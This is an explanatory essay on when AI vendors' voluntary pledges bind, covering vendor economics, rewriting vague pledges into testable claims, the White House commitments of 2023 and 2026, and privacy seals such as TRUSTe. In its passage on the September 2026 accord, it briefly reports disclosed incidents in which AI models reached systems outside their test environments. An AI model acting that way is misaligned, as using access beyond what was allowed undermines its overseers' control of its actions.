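# When Voluntary Trust and Safety Pledges by AI Vendors Carry Real Weight

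## What a vendor's pledge is and what could make it bind

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) products often publish promises about their conduct. A vendor may promise to test its software for bias, keep customers' data out of model training, or have a person review important decisions. A pledge is a promise of this kind that a vendor makes publicly and voluntarily, with no law requiring it.

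The best-known AI pledges are the voluntary commitments that large developers began making to the White House in 2023. Journalists and researchers watch these companies closely, yet their record is uneven. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gives them implementation scores from 13.3% to 83.3%. Most AI vendors get far less attention, so buyers, regulators and investors need a way to judge whether those vendors will keep their pledges.

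Vendors' web pages often mix pledges with other statements, such as descriptions of legal duties, which apply whether or not the firm says anything. *Pramana* (2026) summarises New York City's Local Law 144 as requiring any employer that uses an automated hiring tool to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates ten business days in advance. These duties fall on the employer, so a vendor that promises to test its own software every quarter is pledging more than this law requires of it. Discrimination law may still apply to the vendor. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large seller of screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

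A contract term is a promise to a particular customer, who can sue if the vendor breaks it. A pledge on the vendor's website may also appear in the contract, but a buyer should not assume so without reading the contract.

A certificate is an outside body's statement that a firm met some standard when the body checked, and a seal is the mark that such a body lets the firm display. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that US public agencies use security certificates as a rough guide to a vendor's quality but have nothing comparable for a model's behaviour or bias. Vendors also make statements of values. One vendor in the study wrote of design that ensures customers "can use AI safely, responsibly, and ethically", and it is hard to think of anything the vendor could do that would plainly break that statement.

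### Small vendors and what their buyers can see

An AI deployment vendor builds a product on AI models, usually made by other companies, and sells it to organisations or the public. Many of these vendors are small. Kuehnert and colleagues studied vendors that sell products such as chat assistants, survey analysis and software for evaluating proposals to American state and local governments. Eight of the nine vendor representatives they interviewed worked at organisations of fifty people or fewer.

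These firms seldom make the model at the centre of the product. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry in which firms assemble their products from other organisations' models, data and cloud services, which fragments responsibility. The paper maps about 9,700 organisations, using more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and similar documents. Only about 4,500 of those organisations appear in three or more records, which suggests that most participants leave little public trace.

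A vendor at the end of such a chain lacks some information about its own product. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that application developers send inputs to a model and receive outputs without necessarily knowing what happens in between. Some of the vendors in the government study could not tell buyers what data their product was trained on, because the model's developer had never told them.

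The buyer sees even less. Public agencies often lack the skill to evaluate an AI system or the leverage to negotiate over it, and vendors invoke trade secrets when asked about data or decision logic, as *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes. Cheap purchases and subscriptions, the kind of sale a small vendor makes, can also avoid an agency's review altogether.

Asking the vendor to fill in a form helps only a little. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, gives vendors 23 open-ended questions about their systems. Kuehnert and colleagues read 39 completed forms and found no performance results in 21 of them. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number for it. The coalition's own review mostly checks that the answers are complete and leaves each government to judge whether they are accurate.

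A more basic difficulty is that even expert customers cannot see much of what a vendor promises to do, because it happens inside the company. An employer that uses screening software sees a list of scored applicants, which looks the same whether or not the vendor ran the bias test it promised.

### An example vendor

A hypothetical company of twelve people sells software for screening job applicants. It has 40 customers and revenue of $2 million a year, so the average customer pays $50,000. The software sends each application to a model that a much larger company runs and returns a score to the employer.

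The vendor promises on its website that it tests its software for bias every quarter, does not train on customers' data, and has a human review every rejection. The quarterly tests cost $60,000 a year, which is 3% of revenue and more than the average customer brings in.

Hiring is a good test case because vendors in that market have made vague promises before. *Invisible Filters* (2025) recounts a 2020 review of commercial hiring algorithms by Raghavan and colleagues, which found that vendors often claimed to reduce bias but gave no evidence of improvement and defined bias vaguely or inconsistently.

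The promises also protect different people, which will matter when someone has to complain. Customers have an interest in what happens to their own data. Human review mainly protects applicants, who pay the vendor nothing and may never learn its name. Bias testing also protects applicants, and it may spare the employer a lawsuit.

### When breaking a promise costs more than keeping it

Suppose the vendor's owners care only about money. They will keep a promise if breaking it would cost them more than it saves. For such a firm, a pledge binds when

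saving from breaking the pledge < *q* × *r* × *L*

Here *q* is the chance that someone finds the breach, and *r* is the chance that somebody then acts on it, for example when a customer cancels, a regulator opens a case or a rejected applicant sues. *L* is the money the vendor loses if they do, including fines, refunds, legal costs and reputational exposure (the business it would lose if people learned it had broken a promise). Multiplied together, the terms give the expected loss, which is the average loss across many identical vendors that broke the same pledge. The saving and the chances have to cover the same period.

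Suppose the example vendor saves $60,000 by stopping testing for a year. If the chance of discovery is one in two, and the chance that anyone then acts is one in five, the expected loss is only a tenth of *L*. The pledge therefore binds only if *L* is above $600,000, which equals a year's fees from twelve average customers or three years' fees from four.

The general idea comes from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) assumes that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models a situation closer to the vendor's, in which no court enforces promises and customers can respond to cheating only by no longer buying. A firm in this model keeps its word if the present value of the profit it would lose on future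 sales is greater than the one-off gain from cheating.

They also show that this can fail even when every buyer hears about the cheating. If competition has pushed the price down to what the product costs to make, future sales may earn no profit, in which case the firm has nothing to lose when they vanish. So *L* should count lost profit, and reaching the $600,000 above would take more than twelve customers if part of each fee goes on running the service. By this reasoning, a very low price is a slight reason to doubt a vendor's pledge.

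Klein and Leffler also assume that news of a breach reaches everyone at no cost, and that a disgraced firm cannot return to the same trade under a new name. Neither assumption holds for a twelve-person software company, because most of its market has never heard of it and its founders could close it and open another.

The rule is a simplification that leaves out much of what keeps firms honest. Founders may believe in what they promised, and if they own the company, they can spend its profits on keeping the promise. An engineer may refuse to sign a report on a test that nobody ran. A test that has been on the calendar for three years also tends to happen again out of habit. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, and cite a bargaining experiment whose subjects did better than would be possible in theory if everyone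 lied whenever it benefited them.

Other gaps in the rule have the opposite effect. A vendor can break a promise without deciding to, for example because the one person who ran the tests has left. Multiplying *q* by *L* also treats halving *q* as equivalent to halving *L*. That may be wrong, since Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity. A pledge that fails the rule may still be sincere, but a buyer who accepts it should know that they are relying on the vendor's character.

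### Cheap promises and costly ones

A vendor can publish a pledge on its website at almost no cost. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, and whether it carries information depends on who would want to make it. Farrell and Rabin imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability when the employer does not. If she would be miserable in a job that doesn't suit her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing from the claim. A promise of quarterly bias tests is like the second case, because a vendor wants buyers to believe it runs the tests whether or not it does.

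A costly signal can do better, provided that it is harder or more expensive for the wrong sort of sender to give. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written to explain that year's Nobel prize in economics, sets out Michael Spence's example of education. Suppose that studying teaches nothing useful but comes more easily to productive workers. They may then study to set themselves apart, and employers can rely on the diploma because other workers would find it too much effort to earn. The vendor's $60,000 of testing does not work this way by itself, because buyers cannot see the spending, but a refund offer might. Suppose the vendor promised in its contracts to return a quarter's fees to every customer if an outside auditor found a missed test. A vendor that ran its tests would then risk very little, while one that skipped them would risk $500,000.

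The theory of cheap talk also fits what vendors do and don't disclose. On the governments' forms, 16 of the 39 vendors earned top marks for explaining what their tool was for. A vendor gains little from a customer whom the product doesn't suit, so its interests mostly match the buyer's on this subject. Their interests diverge over test results, and vendors disclose little about those on the forms.

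Costly signals also have drawbacks. *Decoding Intentions*, an AI policy report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns of tensions between transparency, privacy and security. The example vendor would face them if it tried to prove its fairness by publishing applicants' records.

### What older promises can teach

Small AI vendors have not been making pledges for long, so much of the useful evidence comes from other trades. Some of it concerns self-regulation, in which an industry writes rules and applies them to its own members. *Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997) shows that these rules range from purely voluntary standards to rules with the force of law. A single firm's pledge is weaker than most of these because no fellow member has agreed to enforce it.

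Privacy seals are the closest comparison to AI vendors' pledges. Like the pledges, they appear on websites and offer assurance about something visitors can't observe, in this case what a company does with data after collecting it. They also illustrate adverse selection, in which a lax scheme attracts the firms that most need to look trustworthy.

Environmental programmes also deal with harm to outsiders. A factory's neighbours breathe its emissions without buying its products, much as applicants are affected by scores from software that somebody else bought. The environmental field has the longest experience of greenwashing, which means making a firm or product look better for the environment than it is.

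Advertising codes show how an industry body can judge disputed claims one at a time. Ogus explains that self-regulation suits advertising partly because good behaviour there is hard to define precisely in advance. "Fair" screening is also hard to define precisely in advance.

The comparisons have limits. An advertisement is public, so any competitor can read it and object, whereas a rejected applicant sees only one decision and can't tell whether it is part of a pattern. To measure racial bias in hiring decisions, Gao and colleagues showed each of fourteen language models 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except for names typical of Black or White Americans. They found gaps of around three percentage points at most. No applicant could detect that from a single decision, and an employer with a few hundred applicants would struggle to. Ogus cites a prediction that self-regulation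 will survive where the industry body can monitor its members cheaply, but this sort of monitoring is much harder than reading an advertisement.

A vendor's product can also change after it makes a pledge. In the same experiment, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no detectable gap. If the example vendor tests in January and moves to its supplier's newer model in February, the January result describes software it no longer sells. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes that a product built around one model's quirks may be costly to move to another, so the vendor cannot easily leave a supplier whose changes cause trouble. Unlike a chemical company that promises to cut emissions from its own plant, the vendor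 does not own the model its pledge depends on.

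## Reading the pledge for claims that could be shown false

A buyer cannot estimate the chance of discovering a breach without knowing what would count as one, so the first step is to restate the pledge as claims that evidence could contradict. It is usually enough to specify who does what, to which system, how often, by what measure, and where the vendor publishes the result.

A vendor that promises only "responsible AI" answers none of these questions, so *q*, the chance of discovery, is zero and the pledge doesn't bind it, however much it has to lose.

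### Rewriting the example vendor's promises

The example vendor does better than that because each of its three promises names an action, but the promises still leave a lot unspecified. The table gives each promise from the website, a version the vendor could publish instead, and the evidence that would contradict the new version.

| On the website | Rewritten | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
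| We test our software for bias every quarter. | Each January, April, July and October, our head of engineering runs the software our customers are using on 10,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Within 30 days we publish the date, the model version and the gap in pass rates between Black-sounding and White-sounding names. We repeat the test before moving customers to a new model. | A quarter with no published result, or a new model with no new test |
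| We do not train on customers' data. | We do not use applications, or the scores our software gave them, to train or adjust any model. Our contract with the company that runs the model forbids it to do so. We publish that clause and the company's name. | A training file that contains applications, or a supplier contract without the clause |
| A human reviews every rejection. | Our software sends no rejection until a recruiter at the employer has opened the application and recorded a decision. Each quarter we publish the number of rejections, the median time recruiters spent on each, and how often they overruled the score. | A rejection email with no matching entry in the log |

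The bias test needs many pairs to detect a small gap. Suppose that changing the name changes the outcome in one pair out of ten, in either direction. With 500 pairs, the margin of error on the gap is about ±2.8 percentage points, so a single test would miss a true gap of two points more often than not. With 10,000 pairs, the margin falls to about ±0.6 points. The gaps that Gao and colleagues found in language models were around three points at most, so a vendor could faithfully run a small test every quarter and have little chance of finding the problem.

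The rewritten promise is also narrower than the original. A reader of the original might have assumed that "bias" included bias against disabled applicants, which a test that varies only names cannot detect. This is a drawback of precision, but the reader can now see what is missing and ask about it.

The promise about data has a different weakness, the word "train". A vendor that used last year's applications to adjust its pass mark could say it had trained nothing. Narrow definitions left similar loopholes in the Student Privacy Pledge, which American sellers of school software signed. The original promise also covers only the vendor, even though it sends every application to another company's model. The new wording deals with both problems, but a breach would still leave few traces outside the company, so evidence would most likely come from an employee or an auditor.

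The third promise can be checked with rough arithmetic. Suppose each of the 40 customers rejects 3,000 applicants a year. At five minutes each, 120,000 reviews would take 10,000 hours, which is more than five people's full-time work. A company of twelve is unlikely to have five people to spare, so either "a human" means somebody at the employer or the reviews last a few seconds. The rate at which recruiters overrule the score helps to show whether they are reviewing rejections or just clicking through them. A rate of zero over thousands of rejections would be suspicious, though it wouldn't prove that nobody looked.

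A buyer should save a dated copy of whatever the vendor publishes, because firms can quietly drop a promise, as some have done with climate targets.

### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

The commitments that large AI companies made to the White House from 2023 show how much work falls on outsiders when a pledge's drafters leave these questions open. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. All 16 accepted essentially the same eight commitments:

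- testing models by attacking them (red-teaming)
- sharing safety information with governments and other companies
- protecting model weights, the learned numbers that anyone who copies them can use to run the model
- rewarding outsiders who report flaws
- marking AI-made audio and images
- reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do
- researching risks to society
- helping with society's greatest challenges

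The White House gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done any of this. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani wrote their own for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. They then searched each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator the documents showed the company had met.

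Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), though two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the commitments, and all four then settled the disputed scores together. A buyer can run a similar check by asking two colleagues to write down separately what would count as breaking a vendor's pledge. If their answers differ, the vendor should clarify the wording before anyone relies on it.

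OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%. The average score was 53.3%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Every company met the indicator for reporting its model's capabilities, which companies have good commercial reasons to do anyway, but none met the one for helping citizens understand the technology.

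The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper's text lists Palantir, a data analysis company, among the zeros, but its detailed table gives Palantir full marks. If the table is right, the average rises to 23% and the number of companies with zero falls to 10.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have guarded its weights. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so a company that kept its other promises privately would score zero on them. Companies also have a decent reason to say little about security, because the details could help a thief. But at least one company had published enough to earn each of the points on weights, so it was possible to disclose something safely. A zero gives a buyer reason to ask the company for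 evidence, and perhaps to offer to keep it confidential.

High scores have limits too, because the researchers relied on what companies published about themselves and gave credit for any constructive step where a commitment's wording was vague. One indicator required only that the company protect children. Meta earned the point through its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, even though the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitment contains no standard for weighing the partnerships against the encryption, so the researchers had little choice. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because a company might have done the same things without signing.

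### When a commitment fits a different kind of company

Some companies probably scored low mainly because the commitments didn't fit their business. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* criticises the White House for asking the same things of companies with very different businesses, such as stronger security around model weights from companies that mostly don't develop models. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. The researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business was closer to what the commitments describe. The top six scorers also all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build the most advanced models.

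A commitment that doesn't apply to a company can also raise its score. Eight of the 16 companies made no audio or image models, and they all received full credit for marking AI-made audio and images because they had nothing to mark. The example vendor, which only scores job applications, would presumably get the same four points out of 30 without doing anything. That is 13.3%, the same as Apple's total.

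The commitments' scope is also a problem for deployment vendors. In July 2023 they applied to models more powerful than anything then on the market. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. A vendor that builds no models could sign either version without promising anything about its product. None of the 30 indicators covers whether a person reviews individual decisions or what a company does when its supplier replaces a model, though both matter a great deal to job applicants.

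The researchers recommend writing commitments for a particular company or role in the supply chain. They cite the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms. A deployment vendor's pledge can likewise separate what the vendor controls from what its supplier controls. The example vendor controls whether it runs a bias test, but not whether the model company keeps a copy of an application. On the keeping of copies, it can honestly promise only to obtain a contract term, publish it and tell customers if it changes.

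Buyers should be wary when a vendor mentions that its supplier has signed a well-known commitment, because even if true, this may not be evidence of how the vendor itself behaves.

### The White House commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page commitment at the White House. The document goes by two names, so it can look like two agreements. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and explain that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

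*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control over the most advanced models. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.

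The clause about hacking is the easiest to show broken, because a single incident would prove a breach. Before signing, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments. The clause about monitoring is much harder to break, since almost any company that develops models monitors them somehow.

In September the other clauses had no dates, so a company without an auditor could always say that it was going to hire one. This changed in December, when the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out. (The December list names SpaceX where the September reports have xAI.)

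| Deadline | Commitment | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | No such team, though outsiders may have to take the company's word |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | No auditor under contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | No announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | No standards at all; weak ones might still count |
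| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have independent board members meet as a committee and check compliance | Almost nothing, since a company can aim to hold a meeting and not hold it |

The dates are a large improvement. On 1 January, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would also be informative. The roadmap is even easier to check because announcements are public.

As Stan points out, the commitment on auditors sets no deadline for their work, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December and keep its promise even if the auditor never finished. Any report would go to a committee of the company's own board. A stronger commitment would give a date for the first report and require the company to publish at least the report's main findings.

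Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Precise wording doesn't make the agreement enforceable, but it lets outsiders show that a company has missed a deadline, which they must do before anyone can hold the company accountable.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles are much harder to test. King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. After further confidential talks, the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, published ten principles on 4 December.

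It isn't clear who has promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), mentions a palace reception for contributors to the principles, including "participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon", but doesn't call them signatories. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* does call several of the companies signatories, citing the BBC. The difference matters because a company that only took part in a discussion can later say it agreed to nothing.

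Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten of the pledge's headings. Some are opinions, such as "AI is an essential engine of human progress", which a company cannot break. Others describe good outcomes, such as AI that is "safe, honest, and transparent by design", without making anyone responsible for them. No heading contains a date or a metric.

The detail under the headings is more useful. According to Thesis9, which draws on reporting by Politico, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in decisions with very serious consequences, in areas such as health, justice, education and security. Someone could check whether a particular product offers an appeal, but they would first have to settle whether the duty falls on the model's developer, the vendor or the organisation that made the decision. Hiring isn't among the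 areas listed, and "such as" leaves unclear whether it is covered, so the example vendor could endorse the principle and still offer rejected applicants no appeal.

The Ditchley Foundation hopes the principles will help people judge choices and ask good questions about AI, and they may well do that. It doesn't present them as a system of rules. Thesis9 suggests that campaigners and journalists could also quote the principles at a company that later acts against them. This seems plausible in flagrant cases, such as when a company deliberately removes every route to a human appeal. In less obvious cases, the company would probably have a reasonable-sounding reply.

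### The case for broad wording

Some people defend broad wording partly because it leaves vendors flexibility. Nobody yet knows the best way to test hiring software for bias, and a vendor that promises one particular test may be stuck with it after a better one appears. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* accepts that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and work across countries with different laws. It also argues that a commitment can state its goal and the evidence that would show completion without prescribing every step, and that finer detail can go in an appendix. This seems right. The example vendor could promise to publish a bias measurement every quarter, reserve the right to improve the test, and explain each change beside the results.

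Another argument is that broad promises attract more companies, which can then agree on details later. After signing the September accord, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also sees the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but notes that questions remain.

There is only modest evidence for this argument. Microsoft and Amazon took part in the Dumfries House talks but are not among the six signatories of the September accord, as one would expect if vaguer documents drew more companies. But joining a discussion commits a company to less than signing does, and the two companies may have had other reasons for not signing. There is also evidence against the argument. The July version of the White House's 2023 commitments would have left companies whose models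 were behind the best on the market largely untouched. The White House then changed the scope to cover those companies, and eight more companies signed anyway. All six signatories of the 2026 accord later accepted deadlines. Neither case proves much, since it is hard to refuse the White House and hiring an auditor is cheap for a company of that size. Still, they suggest that a bit more precision need not drive companies away.

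Even if broad wording brings in more signatures, each one is less useful to a buyer, because a promise that a vendor could hardly break doesn't help the buyer predict what the vendor will do.

A better defence of broad wording is that a precise promise covers only what its drafter thought of. A vendor that promises a test on names can ignore disabled applicants without breaking its word, which it could not do if it had promised to treat applicants fairly. This argument is good when someone independent decides what "fairly" means, as courts interpret broad legal standards and advertising bodies rule on disputed claims.

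When nobody outside the company decides disputed cases, the company interprets its own promise, and is likely to do so generously. Meta claimed to have met its 2023 commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, which the researchers had already counted as public reporting. Salesforce gave itself credit for paying outsiders who find security flaws, but didn't say that the scheme covered its AI systems. The researchers rejected both claims. A buyer who likes a vendor's broad promise of fairness can therefore ask the vendor to retain it, publish the specific promises alongside it, and name an outsider who will decide whether a disputed case breaks it.

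## Asking which firms choose to sign

A dishonest vendor can copy an honest vendor's well-worded pledge in a few minutes, so a buyer who knows what a pledge means still needs to ask what sort of vendor chooses to make it. Seals offer the best evidence on this, because the bodies that issue them often publish lists of members.

Adverse selection can lead dishonest firms to sign up more often than honest ones. The same problem occurs in insurance. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) cites research showing that people who buy annuities, which pay an income until death, live longer than people who don't.

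### An example with 1,000 vendors

Suppose 1,000 vendors sell screening software, and 800 of them keep their promises while 200 do not. A certifying body offers a seal for $5,000 a year. Vendors pay when they apply, and the body keeps the money even if it rejects them.

A vendor gains less from the seal if it has other evidence of honesty to show buyers. Of the honest vendors, 600 have long-standing customers who will vouch for them, so the seal would add only $3,000 a year to each one's profits. The other 200 honest vendors are new and would each gain $10,000 a year. The 200 dishonest vendors would also gain $10,000 each, because they don't want buyers to contact their old customers.

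If the body checks nothing, the established vendors don't join, since each would lose $2,000 by joining. The new honest vendors and the dishonest vendors all join. Half of the vendors with the seal are then honest, compared with 80% of the whole market, so a buyer would do better to choose a vendor without the seal.

Suppose the body inspects applicants and always passes the honest ones. If it catches a quarter of the dishonest ones, each dishonest applicant can expect to gain 0.75 × $10,000 − $5,000 = $2,500, so they still apply. The table shows what happens as the check gets stricter.

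| Dishonest applicants caught | Expected gain for a dishonest applicant | Honest holders | Dishonest holders | Honest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| 25% | $2,500 | 200 | 150 | 57% |
| 40% | $1,000 | 200 | 120 | 63% |
| 60% | −$1,000 | 200 | 0 | 100% |

The share of seal holders that are honest rises slowly at first and then jumps, because dishonest vendors stop applying once the body catches more than half of them. In a real market, these vendors would differ from one another and drop out more gradually. A check can work without catching every cheat, but one that catches only 40% still leaves seal holders less honest than the market as a whole.

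The fee discourages dishonest vendors only because they lose it when the body rejects them. Without a check, a fee of $9,000 would attract the same vendors as a fee of $5,000. If the seal were free and unchecked, all 1,000 vendors would display it, and buyers couldn't use it to tell honest vendors from dishonest ones.

Expulsion can make up for a weak entry check. Suppose the body catches only a quarter of dishonest applicants at the start, but expels the rest after six months and keeps their fees. A dishonest applicant can then expect 0.75 × $5,000 = $3,750 in benefits, which is less than the fee.

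A seal also becomes harder to protect as buyers come to trust it. If buyers learn that every holder is honest, the seal might become worth $15,000 to a vendor with no references. A dishonest vendor facing the 60% check could then expect to gain $6,000 for a $5,000 fee, and would start applying again.

### TRUSTe and half a million websites

TRUSTe issued the best-known privacy seal for websites. According to Edelman, a group of trustworthy companies founded it because they preferred private certification to the privacy rules the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, was threatening to write. TRUSTe charged members up to $7,999 a year, earned nothing from applicants it refused, and relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments.

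Edelman checked a large American internet provider's list of roughly half a million of the most visited websites and found that 924 had TRUSTe's seal. To judge the sites, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its systems entered a different email address into each web form they found and counted the messages that followed. They also used a separate virtual computer to install each program a site offered and scan it for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

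Of the 924 certified sites, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 other sites (2.5%). Untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to hold the seal. But the seal was only a weak warning sign, because almost 95% of certified sites passed, and a visitor who saw it was probably on a trustworthy site.

TRUSTe's members might have differed from other sites in ways unrelated to honesty. Edelman therefore ran probit regressions, which estimate how each factor changes the chance that a site passes. The coefficient on certification was −0.356 with no other factors included. It shrank to −0.302 when Edelman controlled for a site's traffic, and to −0.276 when he also controlled for its type of address (.com, .org or other). The last figure implies that a site with a 2.5% chance of failing would have about a 4.6% chance if it were certified.

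A more serious worry is that TRUSTe's members tended to run complex sites, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests than a page with no forms or downloads. When Edelman looked only at sites with email forms or downloads, certified sites were still more likely to fail, but the coefficient shrank to −0.187. If a complex site would otherwise have a 5% chance of failing, this implies a chance of about 7% with the seal, or roughly 1.4 times as high. Edelman's headline finding, that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, is therefore correct for the whole list but too strong for a comparison between similar sites.

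Edelman suggests that a seal like this can survive despite being a poor guide because some users learn slowly, which lets later members profit from the good name of earlier ones. The membership lists fit this theory. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (The last figure is below 5.4% because it covers all members, including those outside the list of popular sites.) However, Edelman had no test results from the earlier years, so he judged past members by their later behaviour.

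If this pattern is typical, a new seal for AI vendors may look most credible in its first few years, and the good reputations of its first members would be weak evidence about a company that joined recently.

### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when Edelman first circulated them. It reported that an average of 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website before certification.

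The refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which sites TRUSTe refused. Suppose 1,000 sites apply, TRUSTe certifies 880, and 5.4% of those, about 48, are untrustworthy. At best, all 120 rejected sites were also untrustworthy, and TRUSTe caught 120 of 168 bad sites, or 71%. But then 17% of applicants were untrustworthy, about seven times the rate on the wider web, which would be strong evidence of adverse selection. If TRUSTe instead mostly rejected decent sites with incomplete paperwork, its check caught few of the bad ones.

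The claim about changes also offers only limited reassurance, because rewording a privacy policy would count as a change. Maxmoolah, a certified site that offered "free" gifts, had a policy allowing it to share users' email addresses. After a tester gave it one address, that address received 485 emails per week.

Maxmoolah was one of four sites listed as certified that Edelman had criticised by name. TRUSTe replied that Maxmoolah and the advertising software maker Direct Revenue were no longer members. It said it had never certified the third, FunWebProducts, and had listed it because of a database error. It said the fourth, Webhancer, would have to submit its software to a new certification programme.

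In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman responded that Maxmoolah had held the seal for at least 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least eight. Six sites nearly identical to FunWebProducts had also appeared on TRUSTe's list. Even if TRUSTe listed all seven by mistake and all seven were among the 50 failures, removing them would lower the failure rate of certified sites only to 4.7%.

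TRUSTe complained that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. That alone would not explain the gap between certified and uncertified sites, since a harsh test would fail more of both. Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed, and this connection is a better reason to question his decision to use SiteAdvisor's verdicts as a measure of trustworthiness.

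### Whether the tests matched the promise

TRUSTe's best objection was that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. The seal was supposed to mean that a site told users what it did with their data, gave them a choice and kept to its policy. Edelman's own comparison of the rules shows that the privacy seal did not limit how many emails a site sent or what software it offered. A site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking TRUSTe's rules, so the 5.4% does not measure the share of members that broke their privacy promises.

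Edelman replies that users don't study the rules and treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct. This is a fair defence if the question is whether seals help ordinary people choose websites. It is less useful to an employer who wants to know whether a vendor runs its bias tests, since the employer would want evidence about those tests. The study still bears on who signs up, because it shows that companies with practices many users would dislike found a privacy seal worth having.

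Other evidence is closer to what seals promise. Edelman cites a 2002 study by LaRose and Rifon, who scored 200 sites by hand and found that the privacy policies of certified sites allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites. This supports adverse selection on privacy itself, though the study measured what the policies allowed, not whether the sites followed them.

*Clubbing Seals*, by Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, studied seals that vouch for a website's security and examined that security directly. Van Goethem (2015), summarising the work, reports that the companies issuing the seals did not check thoroughly. A mismatch between what studies test and what seals promise therefore can't explain all the bad results researchers have found for seals.

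### What happened when entry was harder

BBBOnline, the online arm of the Better Business Bureaus, ran a rival privacy seal at a similar price, up to $7,000 a year, but required much more of applicants. They had to join a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen rules on privacy policies and site practices.

Only 3 of the 287 BBBOnline sites in Edelman's data were untrustworthy, or about 1%. This looks much better than TRUSTe's record, but the sample is small. At the ordinary rate, about seven sites would have failed, and luck alone would produce three or fewer failures roughly 7% of the time. None of the regression results for BBBOnline was statistically significant. Edelman writes that the seal's advantage persisted among complex sites, but the published table gives a negative coefficient for them, which would mean that certified sites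 did worse. The data are good evidence that BBBOnline avoided TRUSTe's problem, but only weak evidence that its members were better than average.

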